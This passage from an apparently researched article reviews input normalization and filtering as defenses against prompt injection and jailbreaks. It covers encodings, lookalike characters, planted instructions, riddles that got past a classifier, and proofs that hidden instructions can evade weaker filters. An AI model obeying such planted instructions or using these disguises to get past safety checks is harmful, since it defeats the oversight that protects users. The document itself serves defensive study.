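Normalization removes special notation and escaping adds it, so doing them in the wrong order can undo the protection. Suppose an attacker sends O%2527Brien. The application decodes it to O%27Brien, finds no apostrophe to escape, and then decodes it again to O'Brien, so the apostrophe reaches the database unescaped. MITRE's entry on double decoding includes a real SQL injection that used %2527.

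Escaping also relies on the developer to handle every special character wherever data enters a command. Mondoo's *CWE-172*, a copy of another MITRE entry, says that mixing data with commands is risky but sometimes unavoidable, and that the most cautious approach is to escape or filter everything outside a very strict list of allowed characters. A parameterized query is more robust because the developer fixes the command in advance, with a blank for the name, and nothing in the blank can change the command. The application therefore doesn't have to recognize an attack.

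### Do language models have such a boundary?

Language models have no equivalent of a parameterized query, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A recruiter's system might instruct a model to score job applications, then give it an applicant's CV. If the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the applicant, the model may follow it. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model predicts the next token from the whole prompt.

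David C says that existing defenses, such as detecting injections, training models to prioritize real instructions and marking untrusted text, are attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C therefore concludes that there's a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection, and is especially skeptical of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

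Developers can still make models much more resistant to attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, some models were much harder to attack than others. But an attacker who can try hundreds of times may succeed even against the best model, whereas repeated attempts don't help against a correctly written parameterized query.

The NCSC article compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than the attacker and can be tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. It recommends that developers use ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment, to enforce limits on what the system can do. For example, while a model is reading email from strangers, it shouldn't have access to any tool the developer wouldn't give to a stranger.

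A boundary between data and instructions would do much less to prevent jailbreaks, because the user is allowed to give the model instructions. Something still has to judge whether the request is harmful, and normalizing the input first could help.

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to overwrite parts of a computer's memory, often to run their own code. They say that these bugs make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities and that decades of added defenses have failed to stop them. The lasting solutions, they say, are to prove that the code is correct or to use a programming language, such as Rust, that rules out most of these bugs. They also argue that attackers have the advantage as long as finding a new jailbreak takes much less effort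 than building a new defense.

Williams-King and colleagues argue that safety training fails on encoded and translated requests because developers add it after pretraining, much as engineers had to add security to internet routing after the system was already in use. This explanation is close to mismatched generalization, but they also predict that attackers will keep winning until developers build safety in from the start.

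The paper's two examples of such failures are weak. In one, GPT-4o mini didn't refuse a question in Base64, but its reply was mostly nonsense. In the other, GPT-4o refused a Japanese question that was meant to be about breaking into a car, then answered when the prompt also asked for a reply in English. But the Japanese verb means to break or wreck a car, and the answer was about damaging one. Both models date from 2024, and the paper gives only one reply for each prompt.

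The language results are some evidence against the broader prediction, since Qwen3.5 refused almost all translated harmful requests even though its developers also added safety after pretraining. Safety added this way can evidently fix a particular weakness. Williams-King and colleagues could reply that attackers will move to another weakness, as they did with memory corruption. They prefer to design AI systems with mathematical guarantees or calculated limits on the risk of harm, but they acknowledge that concepts such as human intentions are difficult to state precisely enough for a proof. Developers can't yet switch to a safer kind of language model the way programmers can switch to Rust.

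## What happens when input to language models is normalized first?

Normalizing input before checking it helps against the encodings and character tricks that the normalizer recognizes, but does little against attacks in ordinary wording. Most systems that normalize input also have other defenses, so their results rarely show how much of the protection comes from normalization.

### Fixed rules

The simplest normalizers apply a list of fixed rules. Each rule in this table turns a different string back into "Hello":

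| Rule | String it turns into "Hello" |
|---|---|
| Unicode folding | Ｈｅｌｌｏ, in full-width letters |
| Replace lookalike letters | Hellо, with a Cyrillic "о" |
| Delete invisible characters | Hello, with zero-width characters between the letters |
| Undo leetspeak | H3ll0 |
| Decode Base64 | SGVsbG8= |
| Decode percent-encoding | %48%65%6C%6C%6F |
| Decode ROT13 | Uryyb |

Unicode folding uses tables in the Unicode standard that link variants of the same character, such as the full-width and ordinary "H". The tables don't link the Cyrillic "о" to the Latin "o", because they are different letters. A normalizer needs a separate list of lookalikes, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written text, points out.

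Decoding Base64 takes some guesswork, because ordinary words can also be valid Base64. "Database", for example, decodes to six meaningless bytes. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which looks for personal information in web traffic, decodes a string only if it looks like Base64 and the result is mostly readable text. It also keeps the original string.

The developer then has to decide which version the model should receive. On the web, an application should use exactly the text that passed the check. But passing the model normalized text could spoil many harmless requests, since undoing leetspeak could turn "100" into "ioo". It can also help an attacker by decoding a planted Base64 instruction that a small model couldn't otherwise read. The developer could instead normalize a copy for the check and give the model the original, but then the checker and the model may interpret the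 text differently.

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, normalizing text at inference was an effective defense, but normalizing the training data removed the altered examples that the classifier could have learned from. The final version was therefore trained on raw text.

### A pipeline with 93 patterns

CASCADE is a layered defense for models that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), audited it in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They first published results in April 2026, then corrected them using new runs from August. The first version had presented the results of the rules alone as those of the whole system.

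The rule engine processes each text in four steps:

1. It applies Unicode folding, replaces lookalike letters and undoes leetspeak.
2. It decodes Base64, ROT13, percent-encoding, hexadecimal, octal, HTML entities and Unicode escapes.
3. It makes four views of the text: the original, the normalized text, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lowercase.
4. It runs 93 patterns over all four views, looking for signs of prompt injection, jailbreaks, data theft and misuse of tools.

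The engine checks the original text as well as the normalized version, so an error in normalization can't hide a phrase that was visible from the start. It also scores each text using 50 other terms, and ignores weak warning signs if the text contains everyday words such as "debug" or "explain".

The audit used 3,479 malicious texts and 1,521 harmless ones. This table shows the results for the rule engine alone and for the full pipeline, which adds a comparison with known examples and can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person:

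| System | Texts | What counts as detection | Malicious texts detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | All 5,000 | Any flag | 61.1% | 6.1% |
| Rules alone | 1,255 distinct, unwrapped | Any flag | 43.5% | 6.0% |
| Full pipeline | All 5,000 | Block or referral | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| Full pipeline | 1,255 distinct, unwrapped | Block or referral | 85.8% | 21.1% |
| Full pipeline | All 5,000 | Block only | 0.8% | 1.5% |

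A false alarm rate of 6% is high for a system that processes mostly harmless text. If one text in 1,000 were malicious, about 99% of the rule engine's flags would be false alarms.

The 61.1% detection rate is also inflated. About two thirds of the texts consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the malicious wrappers themselves contain suspicious phrases. A rule based only on the wrapper would detect 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, which is better than the 93 patterns. The unwrapped texts give a fairer estimate, although the developers built the system using the same collection.

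The full pipeline detects far more, but mainly by referring texts to people. It referred 68.5% of all texts and blocked only 51, of which 23 were harmless. Those 23, including a question about resetting a forgotten password, all triggered a component meant for checking a model's output, which the pipeline had run on the first 100 characters of the input. With a Llama 3 model reviewing some of the referrals, the pipeline blocked 42.3% of the malicious texts and 4.7% of the harmless ones, and still referred 38.6% of all texts. Each review took about 2.5 seconds, compared with under a millisecond for the rules.

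The audit also found that the rule module in the pipeline differs from the one tested alone, so the added stages may not account for all of the gain from 61.1% to 94.8%.

Normalization was on in every run, so the audit doesn't measure how much the decoding contributes. One wrapper contains the word "ignore" in percent-encoding, which the rule engine can decode, but the engine flagged only 449 of the 826 texts in that wrapper. This suggests that decoding a suspicious word was not always enough to trigger a flag.

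### Which encodings need a decoder?

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines which forms of text a scanner could catch without a decoding step. The scanner reads product descriptions for AI shopping agents that use AP2, a payment protocol from Google. It looks for 13 patterns, compares the text with harmless texts, and checks for suspicious combinations, such as two email addresses with a phrase about retrieving payment details.

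| Form of the text | Caught without a decoder? | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes | Yes | |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | |
| HTML entities | Yes | |
| Full-width letters | Yes | |
| Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hebrew | Yes | |
| Code blocks, HTML and XML comments | Yes | |
| Identifiers split across fields | Partly | Reassemble the pieces |
| Base64 | No | Decode Base64 |
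| URL encoding (percent-encoding) | No | Decode URL encoding |
| Nested encodings | Not tested | Decode repeatedly |

The table gives a verdict for each form but no success rates, so it is a rough guide to coverage. It also doesn't show which part of the scanner caught which form. The scanner flags texts that differ too much from harmless ones, so it may have caught some forms because they looked unusual.

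The scanner covers other languages partly through keywords, including Hebrew words for "must" and "regulation", so it can wrongly block ordinary Hebrew. It blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts, but in a separate test of 50 texts that were more varied, it wrongly blocked six, two of them because of the Hebrew patterns.

Nested encodings include double URL encoding and compressed data inside Base64. Louck and colleagues propose decoding a text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning it at every level. Repeated decoding is safer for this purpose than on a web server, provided only the scanner uses the decoded copies.

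The scanner is a secondary defense in this system. The main defense compares the signed shopping cart with the products and prices that the agent displayed, so it can detect an altered cart whatever form the attack took. But an attacker can also succeed without altering the cart. When a merchant falsely claimed that a cheaper product had been discontinued, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive one 73.3% of the time. Decoding such a claim wouldn't help, because it contains no command for a scanner to find.

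### Rewriting by a language model

A developer can have a second language model paraphrase the user's request before it reaches the main model, instead of applying fixed rules. Jain and colleagues proposed this in 2023. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as partly effective and notes that the second model is itself vulnerable to injection. Jain and colleagues also tried retokenization, which splits words into smaller tokens than usual. Both methods were mainly a response to attacks that added a string of odd characters to a request. An automated search had tuned those strings to a model, and changing them often stopped them from working.

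Back-translation can mean two different defenses, one of which translates a request into another language and back, for example from English to German to English. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) cites another study's figure of a 60 to 80% reduction in attack success from this method and random rephrasing. Rewording can also help attackers, as an extra round of machine translation did in tests by Ifebi and colleagues.

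Wang, Shi and colleagues proposed the other defense in 2024. The main model drafts a reply, and another model guesses what request would have led to it. If the main model refuses the guessed request, the user gets a refusal. This defense doesn't involve a second language, and it could in principle work for any encoding the main model can read, since the guess would normally be in plain language. Like the 2023 methods, it was a response to models that developers have since replaced.

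#### Paraphrasing in INFUSE

A more recent test found that paraphrasing gave only modest protection against prompt injection. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in files, terminal output and other material that AI agents read during software tasks. Without defenses, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. The paper then compared defenses using five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

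The paraphrasing defense had the agent's own model rewrite what it read as neutral information, removing commands but leaving code and data unchanged. The table compares it with four other defenses:

| Defense | Average attack success rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 44.0% | −14.2 |
| Qwen Guard (classifier) | 43.8% | −14.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% | −16.3 |
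| Labels around untrusted text | 25.7% | −32.5 |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user | 14.3% | −43.9 |

Attacks succeeded more often with paraphrasing against two models, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.9 points for Qwen 2.5 14B, but this could be entirely because the paraphrased runs for these models covered only seven of the ten tasks. In the full benchmark, attacks succeeded about 43% of the time on those seven tasks and 22% on the other three. The last two defenses in the table had the same disadvantage and still did much better than paraphrasing.

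One likely reason for the weak result is that the paraphraser had to preserve code, file paths and structured data exactly, so an instruction hidden in them could survive. The paraphraser might also turn a command into a statement that something is required, which an agent could still act on.

Across the full benchmark, the models completed about 63% of their tasks without an attack and 51% under attack. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues don't give a comparable before-and-after figure for paraphrasing in their analysis of the defenses, so it is unclear how much paraphrasing disrupts ordinary work. The disruption could be substantial, because an installation guide consists largely of commands. Even the repeated instruction, which left the text itself unchanged, affected task performance very unevenly, raising it by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowering it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

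Training did better than paraphrasing in a separate comparison on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 25.8% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it was based on. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.8% and 29.6%. However, these attacks were fixed, and Meta SecAlign did far worse against adaptive attacks in other tests.

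#### Rewriting for a classifier

A language model can also rewrite a request so that a classifier can judge it more easily. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tests a guardrail that does this. The guardrail lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 44% to 6%, but it also flagged 17% of harmless requests. An existing system, NeMo Guardrails, lowered the attack success rate about as much, to 7%. The comparison with unprotected GPT-4o measures the combined effect of the rewriting and the classifier, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would have done as well on the original requests.

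### Translating into English before checking

If a classifier works best in English, the obvious way to extend it to other languages is to translate each request into English before checking it. Published tests of this defense on low-resource languages are hard to find, and the evidence is indirect.

The most encouraging evidence comes from ciphers. In tests by Maskey and colleagues, Llama Guard barely helped when it checked enciphered requests, but it worked well once GPT-4o turned them into English. A good English translation might make a Zulu request just as easy for a classifier to check.

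If a translation error like those in MultiJail turned a harmful request into a harmless English one, the classifier would approve it. Marx and Dunaiski translated conversations into English only for scoring, and they warn that the translation may have distorted the meaning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that translation preserves the harmful meaning of 90% of harmful requests, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and none of the rest. The system will then catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, of harmful requests, and the other 14% will reach the model in their original form. If the model, like the classifier, receives the translation instead of the original, a request that has lost its harmful meaning is no longer dangerous. But people with harmless requests will then get answers to mistranslated questions, especially in the languages that translation systems handle least well.

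Translating input into English first would help most with small models and with classifiers trained mainly in English. It could add little to a model like Qwen3.5-27B, which already refuses almost all translated harmful requests. A useful test would be to give a classifier the same harmful and harmless requests with and without translation, and to have native speakers check where translation changed the meaning.

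### How much does normalization itself contribute?

To isolate the effect of normalization, researchers have to test the same system with and without it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, did this for chatbots that answer questions using retrieved web pages. They planted instructions in 6,200 pages resembling social media posts and tested several open models from 2024. The table shows attack success rates in percent:

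| Where the instruction was | No defense | Unicode normalization | HTML cleaning | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0 | 33.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1 | 29.3 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 27.0 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 7.8 | 23.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 4.7 |

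Normalization cut the success rate of attacks using zero-width characters by two thirds, but lowered the success rates of the other attacks by less than one percentage point. HTML cleaning, which removes hidden parts of a page, had almost no effect on the zero-width attacks. The last column also includes a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence it writes. Normalization added about 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second, so it is worth using even though it mainly helps against one kind of attack.

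It isn't clear how normalization stopped the zero-width attacks. If the invisible characters only separated the letters of an instruction, deleting them would leave a readable instruction for the model to follow. Deletion would work better against instructions written entirely in invisible characters, like those in Graves's tests. Guo and Wei also describe their method as protection against lookalike letters, but the standard Unicode folding they used leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged.

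On 2,350 real web pages, normalization lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 22.7% to 19.1%, and of attacks adapted to get around the defenses from 28.9% to 22.2%. Nearly half of the attacks that still worked were visible commands in the body of the page, which normalization isn't designed to stop.

INFUSE isolates the effect of paraphrasing in much the same way, apart from the mismatch in tasks. It is one of two recent safety studies that isolate the effect of normalization or rewriting, while five others only include it in a larger system or list it as a possible addition. There are probably more studies of both kinds. Three of the five are the CASCADE audit, the payment-agent study and the test of the rewriting guardrail. The other two show how hard it is to tell how much normalization contributes to a system's overall result.

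Ahmed and colleagues normalize Unicode and decode Base64 and URL encoding before checking a user's message for suspicious phrases. A trained classifier also checks the message, the prompt labels each part of the input by its source, and another stage checks the reply. Together, these defenses lowered the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless messages. The researchers measured each layer's contribution, but normalization is only one step in the first layer, so these measurements don't isolate its effect. The test set contains only 284 attacks and 224 harmless messages, from a reported total of 5,080 samples. The paper categorizes attacks by entry point and goal rather than by encoding, so the overall rates don't show how well the system handles encoded attacks.

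*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses normalization to decide when an agent needs the user's approval to run a command. The system asks for approval if the command contains Base64, hexadecimal or text split into fragments. It doesn't have to guess what the encoded text means, but it relies on the user to judge it. On a test of malicious add-on files, the full system raised the share of attacks stopped from 56.7% to 86.7%. It also checks each command against rules for the task and inspects the files before use, and either of these could account for much of the improvement.

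## Where does normalization break down for language models?

Normalizing input before checking it works on the web because developers can know every decoder their software uses, and standards define what a valid input means. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose language model, which can learn a new code mid-conversation and often has to guess from context what a string means. Normalization rules that expose a disguised request can also corrupt ordinary Russian, Persian and mathematical text, and they don't detect a request disguised as a riddle.

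### Nobody can list every decoder

A language model can decode text using any code it learned in training or any rule a user explains to it. A normalizer can cover the well-known codes, but not all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible letter substitutions.

The number of possible keys overstates the difficulty of letter-substitution ciphers. A program can usually solve a long message without trying every key, because the substitutes for common English letters are just as common. Rules that a user makes up are harder to decode. Huang and colleagues taught models new ciphers during a conversation, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a user can also write the rule as a small program. They argue that, in general, the only way to find out what such instructions produce is to carry them out. The normalizer would have to find the rule in the conversation,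 understand it and apply it, which would require another language model.

Users can also nest codes. Putting "Hello" through ROT13 and then Base64 gives VXJ5eWI=, while the opposite order gives FTIfoT8=. The normalizer has to undo the steps in reverse. If it starts by decoding FTIfoT8= from Base64, it gets five meaningless bytes. With ten decoders and three layers, there are 1,000 possible sequences to try. A program can abandon many of them early, since most sentences aren't valid Base64 and two rounds of ROT13 cancel out, but each further layer still multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten.

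Louck and colleagues propose decoding a text until it stops changing. If the decoders included ROT13, this process would never end, because each round would undo the one before. It therefore needs a depth limit, and an attacker can add one more layer of encoding than the limit allows if the model can still decode the result.

Checking more versions also causes more false alarms. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts. If it checked 1,000 versions of every text and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of harmless texts at least once. Most of the versions would be gibberish, so the real figure should be much lower, provided the normalizer can distinguish gibberish from a message.

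### One string, several meanings

The obvious test is to keep a decoded version only if it is readable. This table shows how well that works on five strings:

| String | One reading | Another reading | Does the test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| word | An English word | The bytes C2 8A DD, from Base64 | Yes |
| ends | An English word | "zwl", from Base64 | Only if it looks for real words |
| gnat | An English word | "tang", from ROT13 | No |
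| 4869 | A number | "Hi", from hexadecimal | No |
| VXJ5eWI= | Nothing | "Uryyb", from Base64, then "Hello", from ROT13 | Not if it looks for real words at each step |

The test works on "word" because the bytes C2 8A DD aren't valid UTF-8 text. C2 8A is an invisible control character, and DD starts a two-byte character whose second byte is missing.

Longer strings are easier to judge because their decoded text is less likely to be readable by chance. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 stand for a printable ASCII character, so the chance that *n* random bytes are all printable is (95/256)^*n*, or about 1 in 20 for three bytes and 1 in 150,000 for twelve.

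A stricter test rejects "zwl", but it also rejects "Uryyb", so the decoder never reaches "Hello". A readability test can't distinguish the right reading when both make sense, as with "gnat" and "tang", or 4869 read as a number or as hexadecimal text. A person would use the context, since 4869 is probably a number in a street address and probably text in a puzzle about hexadecimal. Web servers rarely have to guess, because the URL standard reserves the percent sign for marking encoded characters.

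Even Unicode's own tables can give different results for the same character. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by paultendo, compares Unicode's table of lookalikes with its rules for folding variants of a character. Folding turns the long s of old printed books (ſ) into an s, but the lookalike table turns it into an f, so "ſail" could become "sail" or "fail".

### Damage to ordinary text

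The organization that maintains the Unicode standard warns against using some of these rules on general text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the kind of folding that converts full-width letters "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can erase differences in meaning. The other common rules cause similar damage:

| Rule | Before | After |
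|---|---|---|
| Unicode folding | 2⁵ | 25 |
| Unicode folding | 2½ tablets | 21⁄2 tablets |
| Replace lookalike letters | сор (Russian for "litter") | cop |
| Delete invisible characters | Persian for "a letter" | Persian for "names of" |
| Delete invisible characters | Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" | The same word with a malformed first syllable |

The change to the fraction could be dangerous, since 21⁄2 means ten and a half. Folding never changes plain ASCII text, which includes most English and most computer code. For general text, the Unicode Consortium recommends a milder form called NFC. It merges different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. But NFC doesn't change full-width letters, so it wouldn't uncover a request written in them.

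#### Lookalike letters

The lookalike table comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It is meant to help programs compare names, for example to stop someone from registering a username that looks like an existing one. The Consortium treats the converted string as an intermediate result for such comparisons, not as text for people to read. Only some Russian and Greek letters have Latin lookalikes, so converting a whole sentence produces many words that mix two alphabets.

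A more careful normalizer could convert only words that mix alphabets. It would repair a "Hellо" that contains one Cyrillic letter and leave Russian words unchanged. But an attacker can spell some English words entirely in Cyrillic, such as the Consortium's example ѕсоре, which looks like "scope". Searching for such words would flag many legitimate ones, so the Consortium suggests also considering where a word appears. A Cyrillic word that looks like "circle" is normal in a Cyrillic web address but suspicious in front of ".com".

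#### Invisible joiners

The Consortium would similarly allow the zero-width joiner and non-joiner in names only where they affect how neighboring letters connect, as in the Persian and Sinhala examples. A normalizer could keep them in those places and delete them between Latin letters, where they do nothing useful. That would prevent most of the damage, but some hidden differences would remain. In Tamil, for example, most of the sequences this rule allows look the same with or without the invisible character.

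The Unicode Consortium has not maintained its *Unicode Security Considerations* report since 2014, and some of the report's advice may conflict with current standards.

#### Translation

Translation changes text far more than character-level rules do. The French "tu" and "vous" both become "you" in English, and a translator has to choose between "he", "she" and "it" for the Turkish pronoun "o". These distinctions may not matter for a safety check, but they matter to a user who wants help with a letter.

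### Which version should the model receive?

This damage matters less if only the checker uses the normalized text. If the model had to use it too, as the web-security rule requires, many ordinary requests would fail:

| The user's request | What the model would receive |
|---|---|
| What does SGVsbG8= decode to? | What does Hello decode to? |
| Translate this Zulu letter into French. | A letter already in English |
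| Does this web address contain a fake letter? | The address without the fake letter |
| Why does this line of code fail? (It contains an invisible character.) | The line without the error |

Giving the model the original text avoids these failures, but a checker might then treat 4869 as a number while the model decodes it as "Hi". The flaw in Hono was a mismatch of this kind, but with a language model the mismatch can also grow, because a new version may decode text that the old one couldn't while the normalizer's rules stay the same.

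The developer could instead block any text without a single clear meaning, much as Microsoft's patched server rejected malformed addresses. This suits a service that needs only dates or order numbers, because every valid input fits a known pattern. In a general chatbot, it would block puzzles, log files and some languages that the normalizer handles badly.

Another option is to give the model both the original and the normalized text. This keeps the original available for tasks such as decoding, but the model could still find a meaning in the original that the checker missed.

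### Using a language model as the normalizer

A language model used as a normalizer doesn't need a complete list of rules, and it can use context to decide what 4869 means. But it can also fail in ways a fixed rule can't. For example, it may follow an instruction in the text instead of rewriting it, as Ahmed and colleagues noted about paraphrasing.

Safety training might also make the normalizer soften a request, which may be one reason "bomb" sometimes became "boom" in Maskey and colleagues' tests. The checker might then approve the softened version, and the main model could still receive the original. A refusal to rewrite the text would be safer, because the system could treat it as a warning.

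The normalizer is also usually smaller than the model it protects, so it may be unable to read everything the main model can. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit this difference in real products. Using the main model as its own normalizer would reduce the difference but add a step to every request. Reasoning models already do something similar when they write out a coded request in English before deciding how to respond.

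### When there is nothing to decode

If two friends agree that "umbrella" will mean a concert ticket, a normalizer will return the message "I have two umbrellas for Friday" unchanged, because it is already in plain English with normal spelling. The hidden meaning depends on the friends' agreement, which isn't in the text. A riddle needs no agreement, but the reader has to know enough about the subject to solve it. Solving one riddle is also little help with the next, whereas a program that can decode Base64 can decode every Base64 message.

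Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers used riddles, metaphors and innocent-sounding names for chemicals to get past an Anthropic classifier that checked only the model's replies. Some of these replies made sense only alongside the user's message, so a classifier can do better when given both. A classifier can decode a Base64 reply without the user's message, though. Disguises like riddles and metaphors probably make the model's answers less accurate, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss only for attacks whose replies made sense without the user's message.

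Some attacks have no hidden meaning to decode. In the shopping test by Louck and colleagues, a merchant's false claim about a discontinued product steered 17 Google models toward the more expensive product between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. A model can evidently resist such a claim, but only by judging whether to believe the merchant.

### Proofs that no filter can be perfect

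Some researchers argue that parts of this problem have no complete solution. Their proofs cover filters in general, including a normalizer followed by a check, but each proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for a practical defense.

#### Filters that see only the reply

Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that has to judge a model's reply without seeing the conversation. They assume that:

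- the model can apply any reversible rule that the user describes to its reply;
- if a text is forbidden, any coded version that the user can decode is forbidden too;
- the filter doesn't know which codes the user can decode.

Suppose the filter forbids the word "tang" and allows "gnat". The user might have asked for the reply in ROT13, in which case "gnat" means "tang", so the filter has to forbid "gnat" as well. The same reasoning applies to any forbidden text and any allowed one, because some reversible rule always turns one into the other. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length *n* and P is the set that the filter allows, then

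P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The filter must block everything or allow everything.

This conclusion depends heavily on the filter not having the code. A user normally has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter with access to that message can get the code from it too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't cover filters with access to both the input and the output, and that they didn't consider methods for examining a model's internal activations. If a few errors are acceptable, a filter also doesn't need to block "gnat" because of a remote possibility.

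Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about computer programs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behavior is acceptable. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to replies of limited length. They accept this, but point out that detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too.

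Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the rules. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on every program that would ever delete a file doesn't. If a rule fails this condition, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Those texts could still be very rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their proof sets no minimum on the average error rate.

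#### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that check the user's prompt. Their main proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals, and that harmless prompts vary widely. It also assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once.

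In the puzzle they use, the solver takes a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The answer is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Someone who knows the two prime factors of *n* can take a shortcut. Suppose *r* is 2, *t* is 10 and *n* is 77. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. The proof assumes that *n* is too large for the solver to factor.

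In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the answer to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the apparently random word choices of a harmless prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, so it decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one. Unlike Base64, the text has no sign of encoding that a normalizer could detect.

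Ball and colleagues prove that an instruction hidden in a prompt's word choices can survive even if every prompt is rewritten, provided there are watermarks that survive the same kinds of edits. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a company show that its model wrote a text. This is the result most relevant to normalizers, but it is conditional, since Ball and colleagues say fully provable watermarking is still out of reach.

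The proofs also use a model designed to find and follow hidden instructions, so they show only that such a model could exist, not that today's models behave this way. Ball and colleagues respond that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The guard models that couldn't read what the main model could are a milder case of the imbalance Ball and colleagues describe.

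#### What remains possible

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Amer and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators specify an acceptable error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it covers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) found that giving filters more computing power reduced the rate of harmful replies, but the rate leveled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a fundamental limit because the study used keywords to identify harmful replies. Harmless replies containing those keywords would keep the measured rate above zero however good the filter was.

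Developers can also give the filter more information or more computing power. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that separate guard models have no access to the main model's internal state. A probe reads the model's activations, so it could benefit from any decoding the model has already done. Ball and colleagues' main proof doesn't rule out this approach, and it doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. They object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. That objection is weaker when the developer mostly trusts the model and wants a second check on difficult requests.

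For AI agents, developers can check actions instead of text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a defined set of actions if it can inspect and block each action before it happens. For example, if an agent may send email only to approved addresses, an ordinary program can check each address against the list, whether the instruction arrived in English, Zulu or Base64. This protects well against some prompt injections, but it can't stop a chatbot from answering a dangerous question, because the harm is in the text itself.

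## Can a classifier that reads the whole exchange do better?

A classifier that reads the request and the reply together can catch disguised text that separate checks miss. Anthropic described such a system in January 2026. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness, but they asked only about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged only about 1 in 2,000 ordinary queries. The open classifiers that other developers can use are much weaker in low-resource languages, where some do little better than guessing.

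### What does a filter need to understand?

The basic argument for safety-capability parity is that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognize a harmful request or reply written in it. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because a more capable model might hide messages in ordinary-looking text where even human reviewers would miss them. Models can also help attackers find gaps in a filter. When prompted to disguise a request, Claude v1.3 came up with Base64 on its own, and GPT-4 suggested leetspeak in Spanish.

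For parity with the model it protects, a filter needs the same information as the model, including what any private code means. It doesn't need all of the model's abilities, since recognizing a request for a nerve agent is easier than answering it. Developers can provide the information by showing a classifier the whole exchange or by training a probe on the main model's activations.

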